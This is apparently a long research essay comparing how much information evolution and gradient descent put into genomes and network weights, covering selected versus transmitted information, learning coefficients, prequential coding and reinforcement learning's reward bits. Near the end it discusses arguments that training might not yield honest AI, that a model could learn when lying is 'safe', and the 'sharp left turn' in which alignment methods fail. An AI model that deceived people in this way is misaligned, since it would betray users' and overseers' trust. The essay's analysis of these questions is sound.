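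Fitting the data accounts for 1,000 of those bits, and picking f from the functions that fit accounts for the other two. The volume hypothesis concerns only the choice among solutions that fit. A large amount of selected information is therefore weak evidence about whether gradient descent is biased toward some of these solutions, because nearly all of that information may come from fitting the data.

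If training always fits the data and otherwise selects networks in proportion to the baseline, its selected information stays at the minimum of 1,000 bits. Any further preference adds to the total. A process that always ended in one particular millionth of the fitting volume would have at least 1,020 bits. That preference would add only 2% to the bits but could greatly change performance on new data.

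Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training lands in regions strictly in proportion to their volume. Gradient descent moves faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so its results are not spread evenly within a single region. They favour a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which volume mainly affects which region training ends in. If one region had 100 times the volume of another, but training landed five times more densely in the smaller one, training would still end in the larger region 20 times as often.

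Under guess-and-check, baseline probability also affects how well a network generalizes. If a single draw computes the true function with probability p, the search needs at most about 1/p draws on average. Pakman and colleagues describe theoretical work that treats these draws as a finite set of about 1/p candidate predictors. In the simplest generalization bound, ln(1/p) then replaces ln M, the network's capacity. If the true function has probability one in a million, this term is about 20 bits, however many weights the network has.

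### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of the low-loss region around a trained network shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. If the network is at a minimum of the loss, the region where the loss rises by no more than ε has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the LLC. Halving ε therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, which adds about λ bits of improbability.

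If a network has two weights and the loss is shaped like a bowl, λ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect, the bowl becomes a valley and λ falls to 1/2. In general, λ is d/2 for a bowl in d dimensions and lower for a network with redundant weights.

Scherlis and Belrose measured a slope of n/2 for Pythia, which is the maximum possible LLC (λ), whereas LLC studies of real networks find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the results differ because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because the Gaussian baseline limits how much flat directions can contribute. If λ were a tenth as large, tightening the tolerance a hundredfold would add about 10 million bits instead of 103 million.

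The LLC is a rate of change, so it does not give the total number of bits. Two regions can shrink at the same rate even if one is much larger than the other. To estimate the LLC, researchers move the weights randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and measure the average rise in loss.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the LLC to encoding length. In its setup, a sender transmits a description of a network, then uses the network's predictions to compress a dataset. If the region of networks with nearly the same behaviour fills a fraction v of the weight space, its codeword is about log₂(1/v) bits long. With a uniform baseline, this is also the selected information for landing in the region. The two quantities match here because the receiver already knows the architecture and uses the baseline to assign the codewords.

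With n training examples, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, because the data cannot reliably distinguish smaller differences. Describing the network to this tolerance takes roughly λ log₂ n bits. For a million examples, this is about 10 bits per weight if the loss is bowl-shaped, and less if the network has redundant weights. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their source exactly.

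Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether the LLC predicts how far a model can be compressed in practice. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many points in training and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values. For each model, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. A 0.5-nat increase means that the probability given to the correct next token falls to about 61% of its earlier value, on a geometric average. Models with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding, and the relation was close to linear over much of training (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

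The linear fits leave out some points in training, and the LLC estimates depend on the settings of the random search. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model. The results therefore support the estimates' ranking of networks more strongly than their values in bits.

Neither the LLC nor the local volume measures transmitted information, because neither compares the network with those that other datasets would have produced. Urdshals and colleagues do, however, introduce complexity as the amount of information about the dataset in a network's weights, which sounds like transmitted information.

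## How much of the environment or data reaches the genome or weights

Measuring transmitted information requires comparing outcomes across environments or datasets. One way to do this for genomes is to imagine a breeder who sends a message by controlling the environment.

### A message bred into flies

Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines two geneticists, Alice and Bob. Alice is going to prison, where her only way of sending messages is to catch wild fruit flies and breed them in her cell. Prison rules forbid genetic engineering, so she can only choose which flies reproduce. She and Bob agree in advance on a code that matches each message to a breeding criterion. Alice applies her criterion for many generations and releases the last generation on an agreed day. Bob catches one fly, sequences its genome and works out which criterion she used.

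The most information Alice can send this way is the *channel capacity*. It is the mutual information between her criterion and the genome of the fly Bob catches, when she chooses criteria with the probabilities that maximize it. Alice's criterion represents the environment E, so the capacity is the maximum transmitted information. It can be defined even though there is only one history, because it doesn't require the true probabilities of other environments. Genetic drift adds nothing to it, since Bob can't learn anything about Alice's choice from random changes.

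Bob can catch only one fly. If he could catch many, Alice could encode her message in the mixture of flies within a single generation, and each fly would carry only a tiny part of it. Watkins excludes such codes because every member of a species carries the information needed to build a member of that species.

### Why recombination raises the capacity

In Watkins's model, each genome has L binary sites, and Alice chooses one of the 2^L possible sequences as her ideal. In every generation, only the best-matching half of the population breeds. Mutation flips each site with probability u. In the sexual version, each site in a young fly comes from a separately chosen parent, which makes the sites statistically independent.

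If Alice is equally likely to choose any ideal, Bob is equally likely to see any genome. The shared part is then zero against a uniform baseline, so selected and transmitted information are equal.

Let p be the fraction of sites that match the ideal once the population has settled. At that point, the loss from mutation equals the gain from selection:

2u(p − ½) ≈ 0.8 √(p(1 − p)/L)

The square root is the standard deviation of the matching fraction among flies, and the breeding half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. In a very long genome, p is only slightly above ½, so p − ½ is about 0.2/(u√L). Each site then carries about 2.9(p − ½)² bits. Multiplying by L sites cancels the genome length:

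capacity ≈ 0.115/u² bits

With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, a genome can carry at most about 115,000 bits. A genome of a million sites would carry about 100,000 bits, even though only 69% of its sites would match Alice's ideal.

Bob can combine sites in such a genome, since he can't rely on any single one. If Alice encoded each bit of her message at 51 sites, a majority vote would recover it correctly about 99.8% of the time. This simple code would carry nearly 20,000 bits, and better error-correcting codes could come closer to the limit.

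Alice could instead use a short genome and keep every site correct. In Watkins's model, this works only if more than half of the copies have no new mutations, which limits the genome to about 0.69/u sites. At the same mutation rate, she could send only about 690 bits.

The long-genome result requires a population larger than about 1/(4u), or 250 flies in this example, because drift removes too much variation from smaller populations. Even with 500 flies, drift reduces the limit from 115,000 bits to about 77,000.

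Asexual flies would have a much lower capacity. Each offspring copies a single parent, so Alice can select only among variations that come from new mutations. Even if she bred only from the best fly in each generation, the capacity would grow no faster than log(N)/u, where N is the population size and u is the mutation rate. With 500 flies and the same mutation rate, it would be roughly 7,000 bits. Watkins calculates that an asexual population would have to be exponentially large in 1/u to match a sexual one.

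These capacities assume that Alice ranks every fly exactly and never changes her criterion. The formula also doesn't apply directly to mammals, because at a mutation rate of 10^−8 it gives about 10^15 bits, far more than a mammalian genome can store.

Watkins suggests that real organisms might use diffuse codes. Basic cell machinery needs exact sequences, but gene regulation and development might respond to weak signals spread over many sites. He notes that sexual organisms usually have larger genomes with more apparent junk DNA, which could provide room for such codes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because large genomes have other possible causes. Watkins also says it is unknown whether diffuse codes can evolve and remain stable.

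### Signal sent and signal retained

Each generation of selection involves far more bits of choice than one genome retains. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Wei Dai counted the ways to choose which half of a population survives. For 1,000 individuals, there are about 2^995 ways, so specifying the survivors takes about 995 bits.

Yudkowsky replied that a human observer could extract this much information from a message deliberately encoded in the choice of survivors. He did not think the same amount would end up in the allele frequencies of a gene pool reshuffled by sexual reproduction.

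Phil Goetz later reached nearly the same count with a different argument. Sorting N individuals by fitness takes about N log₂ N bits. If someone has already divided them into a fitter half and a less fit half, sorting within the two halves takes N log₂(N/2) bits, so the division must have supplied the difference of N bits. By contrast, if someone divides the population arbitrarily and then learns which half is fitter on average, the answer supplies only one bit. Goetz later added that N bits spread over N genomes is only one bit per genome.

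Watkins's model, in which Alice chooses which flies survive, gives a lower figure for one genome. Her first selection from a random population takes 995 bits to specify but, as in MacKay's model, adds only about 0.46 bits to a genome. Later generations add more, so after 100 generations a fly could carry about 4,600 bits if its genome is long enough, mutation is rare and the population keeps its variation.

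Yudkowsky's reply is therefore right for a single genome but too strong for the whole population. An observer who had recorded all 1,000 starting genomes and then sequenced the entire next generation could almost tell from the allele frequencies which half had bred, given enough sites.

Even then, most of the recovered bits would describe the starting population rather than the environment, because which half survives depends on which genomes were present. If only four environments were possible, the full list of survivors could provide at most 2 bits about which one the population was in, however large the population was.

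### Adami's measure of information about the environment

Biologists who work with real sequences can't choose the environment the way Alice does. Adami's measure quantifies how much one fixed environment restricts the sequence. Process A showed that this is selected information measured against a uniform baseline.

Adami applied the measure to the homeodomain, a protein segment of 57 amino acids. Each site can hold any of 20 amino acids, so its maximum entropy is about 4.32 bits, and the maximum for the segment is 246 bits. He used 810 rodent sequences to estimate how often each amino acid occurred at each site, calculated the entropy of every site and subtracted the total from the maximum. He also corrected for sampling bias, because small samples miss rare variants and underestimate the entropy.

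The estimate for the rodent homeodomain was about 109 bits. A separate estimate from 903 primate sequences was about 110 bits, the same within statistical error, although some sites varied more in one group than in the other. Adami treats the rodent and the primate as different environments for the protein. If the two are equally likely, a sequence can transmit at most one bit about which one it came from, even though each version has over a hundred bits by Adami's measure.

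Adding up the entropies site by site assumes that the sites vary independently. Shared ancestry can also distort the estimate. Related species may have the same amino acid at a site because they inherited it and have had too little time to diverge, but the calculation counts this similarity as an effect of selection.

Digital organisms avoid the ancestry problem because experimenters can test mutants directly. *Is information a selectable trait?* (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014) used Avida, in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. Each program had 100 instructions drawn from 26 kinds. To measure a program's information, the researchers tried all 26 instructions at each site and counted how many left the program's fitness unchanged or improved it. A site's contribution ranged from zero bits, if all 26 met this test (maximum entropy), to about 4.7 bits, if only the existing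 instruction did.

Of the starting program's 100 instructions, 15 formed a copying routine and 85 did nothing. The program held about 70 bits of information, a little less than 15 instructions' worth. Over 14,000 generations, the programs gained information as they evolved to perform calculations that the environment rewarded, although the estimated amount sometimes fell. Mirmomeni and colleagues attribute these drops to the roughness of the estimate, which ignores interactions between sites.

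Ignoring interactions between instructions can cause a large error in the estimated information. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, tested all 5.43 trillion Avida programs of nine instructions. Only 36,171 could copy themselves. The information needed for self-copying is minus log₂ of the fraction of programs that can do it, or about 27 bits. One of these 36,171 programs lost the ability after any single change. Testing only its single mutants would suggest that all nine instructions were fully specified, and so that self-copying needed about 42 bits.

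The measure can be used for one sequence because it fixes the environment, whereas Shannon's mutual information requires two variables that can both vary. Its value depends on which environment is fixed, so it can change while the genome stays the same. Mirmomeni and colleagues point out that an abrupt change in the environment almost always reduces the information, because sequences adapted to the old conditions may be useless in the new ones. Transmitted information about the old environment would not disappear so suddenly, because an observer could still learn about past conditions from an organism no longer suited to present ones.

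### What a network can learn from its data

A training set's size on disk, its entropy and the information a network takes from it can all be very different. A file that repeats one random 100-bit string a million times takes up 100 million bits, but its entropy is only 100 bits. A network needs only about 100 bits of information about the string to predict everything after the first copy. A file of 100 million independent random bits is the same size, but its entropy is 100 million bits and no part of it helps predict the rest.

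Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate learnable structure from randomness for an observer with limited computing time. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average length of the data when encoded with its predictions

The first term is the *epiplexity*, or structural information, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything the program cannot predict. The time limit matters because some data only look random. For example, a pseudorandom number generator can expand a short seed into a long sequence. If no fast program can detect the pattern, the sequence has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

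Finzi and colleagues tested this distinction with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of binary cells, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes eight bits. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates.

For rule 15, the loss dropped quickly and levelled off, because the pattern is simple. For rule 30, the models made no progress. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of the structure. Rule 54 produced the most epiplexity, although its rule is no longer than the other two.

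Natural data can also be large without having much learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most total information but the least learnable structure, or epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Even for the text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

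### Predict, pay, then train

*Prequential coding* estimates how much structure a network has learned. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. For each item of data, the network assigns a probability to every possible item, and the sender encodes the actual one in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it was assigned. Both sides then train their networks on that item, so the networks stay identical. The total message length is the sum of the losses, each measured before training on that item.

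For example, suppose the data are 1,023 ones in a row, and after seeing k ones a simple predictor assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) to the next item being a one. The first item takes one bit to encode, the second takes about 0.58 bits, and each later item takes fewer. The total is exactly 10 bits. The final predictor could encode the same sequence in about 1.4 bits because it already expects ones. The difference, about 8.6 bits, is the number of extra bits needed while the predictor learns to expect them.

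The same subtraction works for a neural network. On a graph of loss against the amount of data, the result is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calls this area the excess loss and uses it to estimate the description length of the final model. By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

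The method doesn't require encoding the weights directly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this as an advantage for studying fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network, because the number of weights is a poor indicator of how complex the learned change is.

### The area above the final loss

Loss curves often approximately follow a power law:

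L(t) = L∞ + A·t^(−α)

Here t is the amount of data seen, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. The total cost of encoding T tokens while learning is the integral of the curve:

L∞T + A·T^(1−α)/(1 − α)

Encoding them all at the final loss would cost

L∞T + A·T^(1−α)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the area above the final loss:

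A·T^(1−α)·α/(1 − α)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted a formula of this kind to the losses of many language models. The fitted data term has A = 410.7 and α = 0.28, with t in tokens and the loss in nats per token. For a trillion tokens, the area is about 70 billion nats, which is 100 billion bits or 12.6 gigabytes. This averages about 0.1 bits per token.

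The text itself contains far more information. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that an unlimited network trained on unlimited data would still have a loss of 1.69 nats per token. Using that value for L∞, the loss after a trillion tokens is about 1.87 nats, so encoding the text at the final loss takes 2.7 trillion bits. The area is about 4% of the total code. This share shrinks with more data because ten times as many tokens make the area only about five times larger.

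The calculation treats the formula as the loss curve of one continuous run, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to results from many separate runs. The formula also gives impossibly high losses for the first million tokens or so, but those tokens account for less than 0.1% of the area.

A more serious problem is that the area doesn't depend on network size in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Size affects only L∞, which cancels out, so the area is 100 billion bits for every network trained on a trillion tokens. But a network with a million 16-bit weights can store only 16 million bits. At the 3.5 bits per parameter found in the random-string experiments, a model with 8 billion weights could memorize only about 28 billion bits. The area is therefore likely to overstate what many networks retain.

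Finzi and colleagues found a similar overestimate when they compared prequential coding with a stricter method called *requential coding*. A teacher network generates artificial training text for a student network, and the sender transmits each generated token. The exact tokens don't matter as long as they come from the teacher's distribution, so the average number of bits per token is only about the KL divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. The total, plus a small overhead, is the length of an actual code for the student. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, although the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly.

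The prequential estimate has no general guarantee because it is the difference between two upper limits on description length, which need not be an upper limit itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential excess can bound a different kind of description length, the code length of the trained weights under a code based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces for the given inputs.

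### Why the area is not transmitted information

The area measures how much the network's predictions improved during training. I(W;D) measures how much the final weights W reveal about which training data D the network received. Either quantity can be large when the other is zero.

In the example with 1,023 ones, the area is 8.6 bits. If the source can produce only ones, every training set is the same, so the final predictor contains no information about which training set was used, and I(W;D) is zero. Language models are a less extreme case. A network would learn English grammar from either of two large samples of English text. Learning it adds to the area in both cases, but adds little information about which sample was used. If the possible datasets included other languages, learning English grammar would contribute more to I(W;D).

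Random data produce the opposite result. If a network sees each random string only once, its loss on the next string never improves, and the area is zero. The weights may still retain traces of the strings, which someone who knew the possible datasets could use to identify the one the network trained on. I(W;D) would then be positive.

The speed of learning also affects the area. Two training procedures could reach the same final network, but the slower one would have high losses for longer and therefore a larger area, even though its weights would contain no more information.

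Computation can build structure in the weights without any uncertainty about the data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short and fixed, yet the weights contain megabytes of information about how to play well. If the rules are the only data and could not have been different, the transmitted information is zero.

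### One token or one reward

Next-token training gives the network the correct next token at every position in the text. At a loss of 1.87 nats, each token carries about 2.7 bits of surprise on average, of which the network retains only a small part.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reaches a similar figure from storage capacity. It assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it trained on 10 trillion tokens. This gives about 3 bits of capacity per token, roughly enough to store everything the training signal contained. But capacity does not show how much the network learned. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an area of only about 0.05 bits per token for 10 trillion tokens.

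Reinforcement learning (RL) often provides much less feedback. The model makes a whole attempt at a task, called an episode, and receives a reward at the end. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum when the model has an even chance of passing. With a 1% chance of passing, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always a fail.

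*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that an episode can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. An episode of 10,000 tokens with one bit of reward provides far less information than the same length of ordinary training text, which contains about 27,000 bits of surprise.

The tokens the model writes do not add information about the right answers. Anyone with the starting weights, the questions and the random seed could reproduce the model's first attempts exactly, but they would also need the rewards to reproduce the rest of its training. With everything else known, the final weights can therefore contain at most one bit per episode about the rewards.

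This limit does not cover information about the questions. When training reinforces a successful attempt, the change in the weights depends on the question as well as the reward. The weights could therefore reveal which questions the model practised on, and the total transmitted information could exceed one bit per episode.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines how much capacity such training needs. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the nearly 17 million weights. The smallest version of LoRA, called rank 1, trains one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and adds their product to the table.

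In the lab's experiments with mathematics problems, RL with rank-1 LoRA performed as well as RL on all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a blog summary with the same title, gives the figures for one experiment. The experiment used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million trainable parameters. By the same calculation, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, could supply at most 5.3 million bits.

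Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends smaller LoRA ranks for RL because each episode supplies about one bit. The experiments are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA has enough capacity for other fine-tuning on typically sized datasets, where the training signal is much denser. Small updates may work partly because the starting model needs little change.

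### When a small update changes a lot

A much smaller update can still have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

Their method, TinyLoRA, spreads those few numbers across many weights. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the method first finds the main directions in which a table of the original weights transforms its input. It then generates fixed random matrices that mix these directions. Each trained number sets the strength of one matrix, and the sum of the scaled matrices determines the change to the table. Someone who has the original model and the random matrices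 needs only the 13 numbers to reconstruct the new model.

The update has a capacity of 208 bits, so it could transmit at most 208 bits about the RL training data. This does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change. Suppose a network already contains two complete behaviours, and one bit selects between them. With the bit set to 0, it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, and with the bit set to 1, it answers them all correctly. Changing the bit from 0 to 1 raises the probability of answering every question correctly from 2^−1000 to 1. Measured against the old behaviour, that is 1,000 bits of selected information from a one-bit update, which is possible because earlier training supplied the rest.

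A smaller improvement, measured in bits, can also exceed the size of the update. If a model's chance of solving each of 1,000 problems rises from 50% to 91%, the KL divergence is about 0.56 bits per problem, or 560 bits in total. A 208-bit update could produce this improvement because the same change helps with many problems at once.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example solutions token by token, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the RL results. One possible reason is that example solutions contain many details of wording and layout, and learning these also lowers the training loss. A pass/fail reward depends on such details only if they affect the answer.

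Small updates are evidence that the starting model was already close to one that could solve the problems. They do not prove that RL can only bring out existing abilities, a claim that some people base on its low information rate. Millions of bits are enough to specify a substantial program, and AlphaZero began with random weights and no human games to imitate. Its weights gained their structure through a great deal of computation on simple rules.

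A small update can also provide a guarantee against overfitting. A 208-bit update can produce at most 2^208 different models. With 10,000 independent training problems, the capacity bound limits the gap between training and test accuracy to about 9 percentage points, with 99% probability. Counting all 128 billion bits of an 8-billion-parameter model would give a limit above 200,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the gap cannot exceed 100. The 9-point limit holds only if the original model and the random matrices were fixed independently of the training problems. If the original model had already trained on some of those problems, the 208 bits would not include what it had learned from them.

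## Comparing evolution and gradient descent in each quantity

The table below compares the earlier estimates for the human lineage, Pythia 31M and a language model with a trillion parameters. An empty cell means no estimate exists.

| | Human lineage | Pythia 31M | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information (capacity) | 6.2 billion bits | 0.5 billion bits | 16,000 billion bits |
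| Selected information | 0.1 billion bits since the Cambrian | 1.2 billion bits | |
| Transmitted information | | | |

The network capacities are calculated at 16 bits per weight. The estimates of selected information come from Kimura for the human lineage and from Scherlis and Belrose for Pythia.

The human genome has about 12 times the capacity of Pythia, but Pythia has about 12 times the selected information of the human lineage. The matching ratios are a coincidence. Someone could argue that either evolution or gradient descent did more by citing only capacity or only selected information.

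Only upper limits are known for transmitted information. A human genome can carry at most 6.2 billion bits. The memorization experiments found limits between 0.78 and 3.83 bits per parameter, which would give Pythia a maximum of 24 to 119 million bits. Nobody has measured how much of this capacity Pythia uses, or how much of a human genome would have differed in another environment.

### Why the selected row is not like for like

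The two figures for selected information use different baselines. Kimura resets the baseline each time one allele replaces another, while Scherlis and Belrose use a single baseline, random initialization. Kimura's total would fall to at most 3.3 million bits if it were measured against long-run neutral evolution.

Another difference is that Pythia began as random numbers, whereas Kimura's total begins with Cambrian animals that already had working cells. According to *Information theory and FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, about 64% of known protein domains (the modules that make up proteins) evolved before eukaryotes split from prokaryotes some two billion years ago. Kimura's total excludes the selection that produced them. A closer comparison would be with a network that had already learned one task and was learning another.

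The two figures also differ in which outcomes they treat as the same. Pythia's figure includes the chance effects of one training run, whereas Kimura's covers only favoured alleles, not changes due to drift. Kimura's figure also has no tolerance for small differences, because every replacement counts in full however little the new allele changes the organism.

The nearest genomic equivalent of a local volume would be the share of DNA sequences that match one human genome at every site that matters and vary freely elsewhere. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share ranges from 664 million bits, if only the constrained sites matter, to 6.2 billion, if every site does.

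| Figure for the human lineage | Bits | Pythia's 1.2 billion bits as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements since the Cambrian, against long-run neutral evolution | At most 3.3 million | At least 360 |
| Kimura's total | 100 million | 12 |
| All constrained bases | 664 million | 1.8 |
| One exact genome | 6.2 billion | 0.2 |

The same facts about genomes and networks can therefore give Pythia a lead of several hundredfold or no lead at all. All the multiples may also be too high, because Pythia's figure is roughly an upper limit.

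### Totals and rates

Dividing the totals by time or by number of steps can change the ranking again. Kimura estimated the rate of gain at 0.29 bits per generation, while the bound from Hledík and colleagues allows up to 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000. If Pythia was trained with 100,000 updates on 2 million tokens each, which is close to its actual schedule, it gained an average of 12,000 bits per update.

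A generation and an update both consist of many smaller trials, and the comparison depends on what counts as one trial.

| Unit | Human lineage (upper limit) | Pythia 31M (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation or update | 600 bits | 12,000 bits |
| Life or token | 0.06 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Life or 2,000-token passage | 0.06 bits | 12 bits |

Pythia's figure is 20 times larger than evolution's in the first row and 200 times larger in the last. In the middle row, evolution's figure could be ten times larger. There is no obvious reason to match a life with a token rather than a passage or a whole batch.

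A process can also have a higher total than another but a lower rate. A network with a hundredth of Pythia's weights, but the same number of bits per weight and the same number of updates, would have 12 million bits of selected information, about an eighth of Kimura's total. But it would gain 120 bits per update, roughly 400 times Kimura's rate per generation. Evolution would have the higher total only because it ran for many more steps.

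### A few bits per generation and a 750-megabyte genome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine a rate with a capacity in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want to explain why training an AI would not reproduce human values, even in an environment like that of early humans.

They argue that natural selection could encode only a handful of bits per generation in hominids, and had to fit everything into a genome of 3 billion bases, or about 750 MB. For every batch of tokens, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of billions or trillions of parameters would have affected the predictions. They conclude that gradient descent has a much wider "information bottleneck", and learns far more from a thousand batches than selection encodes in a thousand generations.

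The genome has a capacity of 750 MB, and a trillion-parameter model has about 2,600 times as much, so it is correct that large models have more capacity than the genome. But the difference depends on the model's size rather than on gradient descent, which also produced a Pythia model with less than a tenth of the genome's capacity.

The handful of bits per generation is a rate of gain in selected information. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky had earlier estimated this rate at about 1 bit per generation for mammals, shared among all the variants under selection. He and Soares present the rate as a consequence of mathematical bounds, but the newer bound allows hundreds of bits. The true rate may still be a handful, since the bound applies under favourable conditions that probably seldom held, but the low rate would then be an empirical estimate rather than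 a mathematical limit.

Six million years of hominid evolution at 20 years per generation is 300,000 generations. If selection added five bits per generation, it would have added 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes, which is less than 0.03% of the genome's capacity. At that rate, the size of the genome would hardly have limited how much information selection could add in hominids.

A single pass-or-fail reward can change every weight in a model, yet it provides at most one bit of information about the right answer. The argument about gradients therefore can't use the number of weights that change as a measure of information.

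The claim about a thousand batches and a thousand generations is better supported. A thousand generations add 290 bits at Kimura's rate and at most 600,000 under the newer bound. A thousand batches of 2 million tokens each contain 2 billion tokens, for which the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an area of about 1.1 billion bits above the final loss. The area tends to overstate what a network retains, but even 1% of it would be 11 million bits, if the network had room for them.

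The gap between evolution and gradient descent is smaller for reinforcement learning. A thousand batches of 256 pass-or-fail attempts supply at most 256,000 bits about the rewards, which is far above Kimura's rate but below the newer bound on selection.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is about encoding length and doesn't depend on the rate. Its premise is that genes have to build a brain from compact instructions, which the genomic-bottleneck estimates for the human cortex support. They suggest that selection made humans genuinely friendly and honest partly because a genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Gradient descent sets the parameters directly, so it can store many separate patterns of conversation.

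The premise does not establish that real friendliness has a shorter encoding than the alternatives, or that it would be less convenient for a network. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions. In a footnote, they add that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it varies how genes build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts parameters within a fixed design. Counting bits does not capture this difference, because the baseline for a network already includes its design.

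Yudkowsky and Soares also use the wide bottleneck to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four serial operations each, so it can perform only about 500 serial steps per token. They guess that it relies on an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns. Serial depth limits computation, and two networks with equal capacity can differ in it. They call the explanation a "wild guess" and thought the models of August 2025 were already somewhat less shallow.

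### Pope's count of learning steps

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares selection with learning inside a brain. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalize to many new areas while the methods for keeping it aligned with human aims fail. Some people who expect it cite human history, in which people's abilities rapidly outgrew what evolution had built into them.

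Pope replies that this happened for a reason specific to evolution. At two updates per second, a brain performs about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution performs one. He says lifetime learning received "billions of times more optimization power" than evolution. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

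The 1.2 billion is a number of steps, so converting it into information requires knowing how many bits each step adds and how many of those bits last. Pope assumes that a brain update accumulates at least as much information as a generation of selection, and probably more. At Kimura's rate, culture would then gain about 35,000 bits (about 4 kilobytes) per generation from one person's learning. At the newer bound on selection, it would gain 9 megabytes. But many brain updates may add nothing lasting, because later ones overwrite them.

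Pope's main argument does not depend on the ratio. It requires only that animals learned much more in a lifetime than selection added per generation, and that before culture, almost none of that learning reached their descendants. Both claims are plausible on any reasonable count. If they are true, a way to pass on learning would produce a sudden jump.

Pope argues that AI developers have no similar reserve to draw on. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and he doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as its final training run. This step of the argument compares two amounts of computation, so it needs no conversion into bits. The argument doesn't settle how much ability an AI could gain by other routes. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out their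 own training data.

His argument also shows that the comparison depends heavily on the choice of biological counterpart. A trillion-parameter model can store about 2,600 times as much information as the human genome, but only about a sixtieth of the bits needed to list the connections in one person's cortex.

### From bits to intelligence

*Information theory and FOOM* instead compares the information in genomes with the intelligence it produces. The post argues that evolution has added information more and more slowly, since most protein domains are very old, while intelligence has risen faster and faster. Half of the information in human DNA would build a bacterium at best, and 95–99% would build a chimpanzee. The post concludes that if an AI could use existing knowledge as efficiently, it might make vastly more discoveries from it than people have.

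About four-fifths of the constrained bases that Christmas and colleagues identified individually lie outside protein-coding sequence, but the first step treats new protein sequence as nearly all the information in a genome. A slowdown in new protein domains is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in selected information.

A commenter objected more generally that the post confuses the bits needed to copy a genome with the bits gained about the outside world. If someone cuts up a working program and rearranges the pieces, the result has the same length, and so the same capacity, but it probably does nothing useful because the selected information for the program's task is gone.

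The post is still right that a small difference in bits can go with a large difference in ability, as in the 13-number update to a language model. But this makes it harder to infer ability from bits, including in the post's later forecast.

### Counting trials and computation

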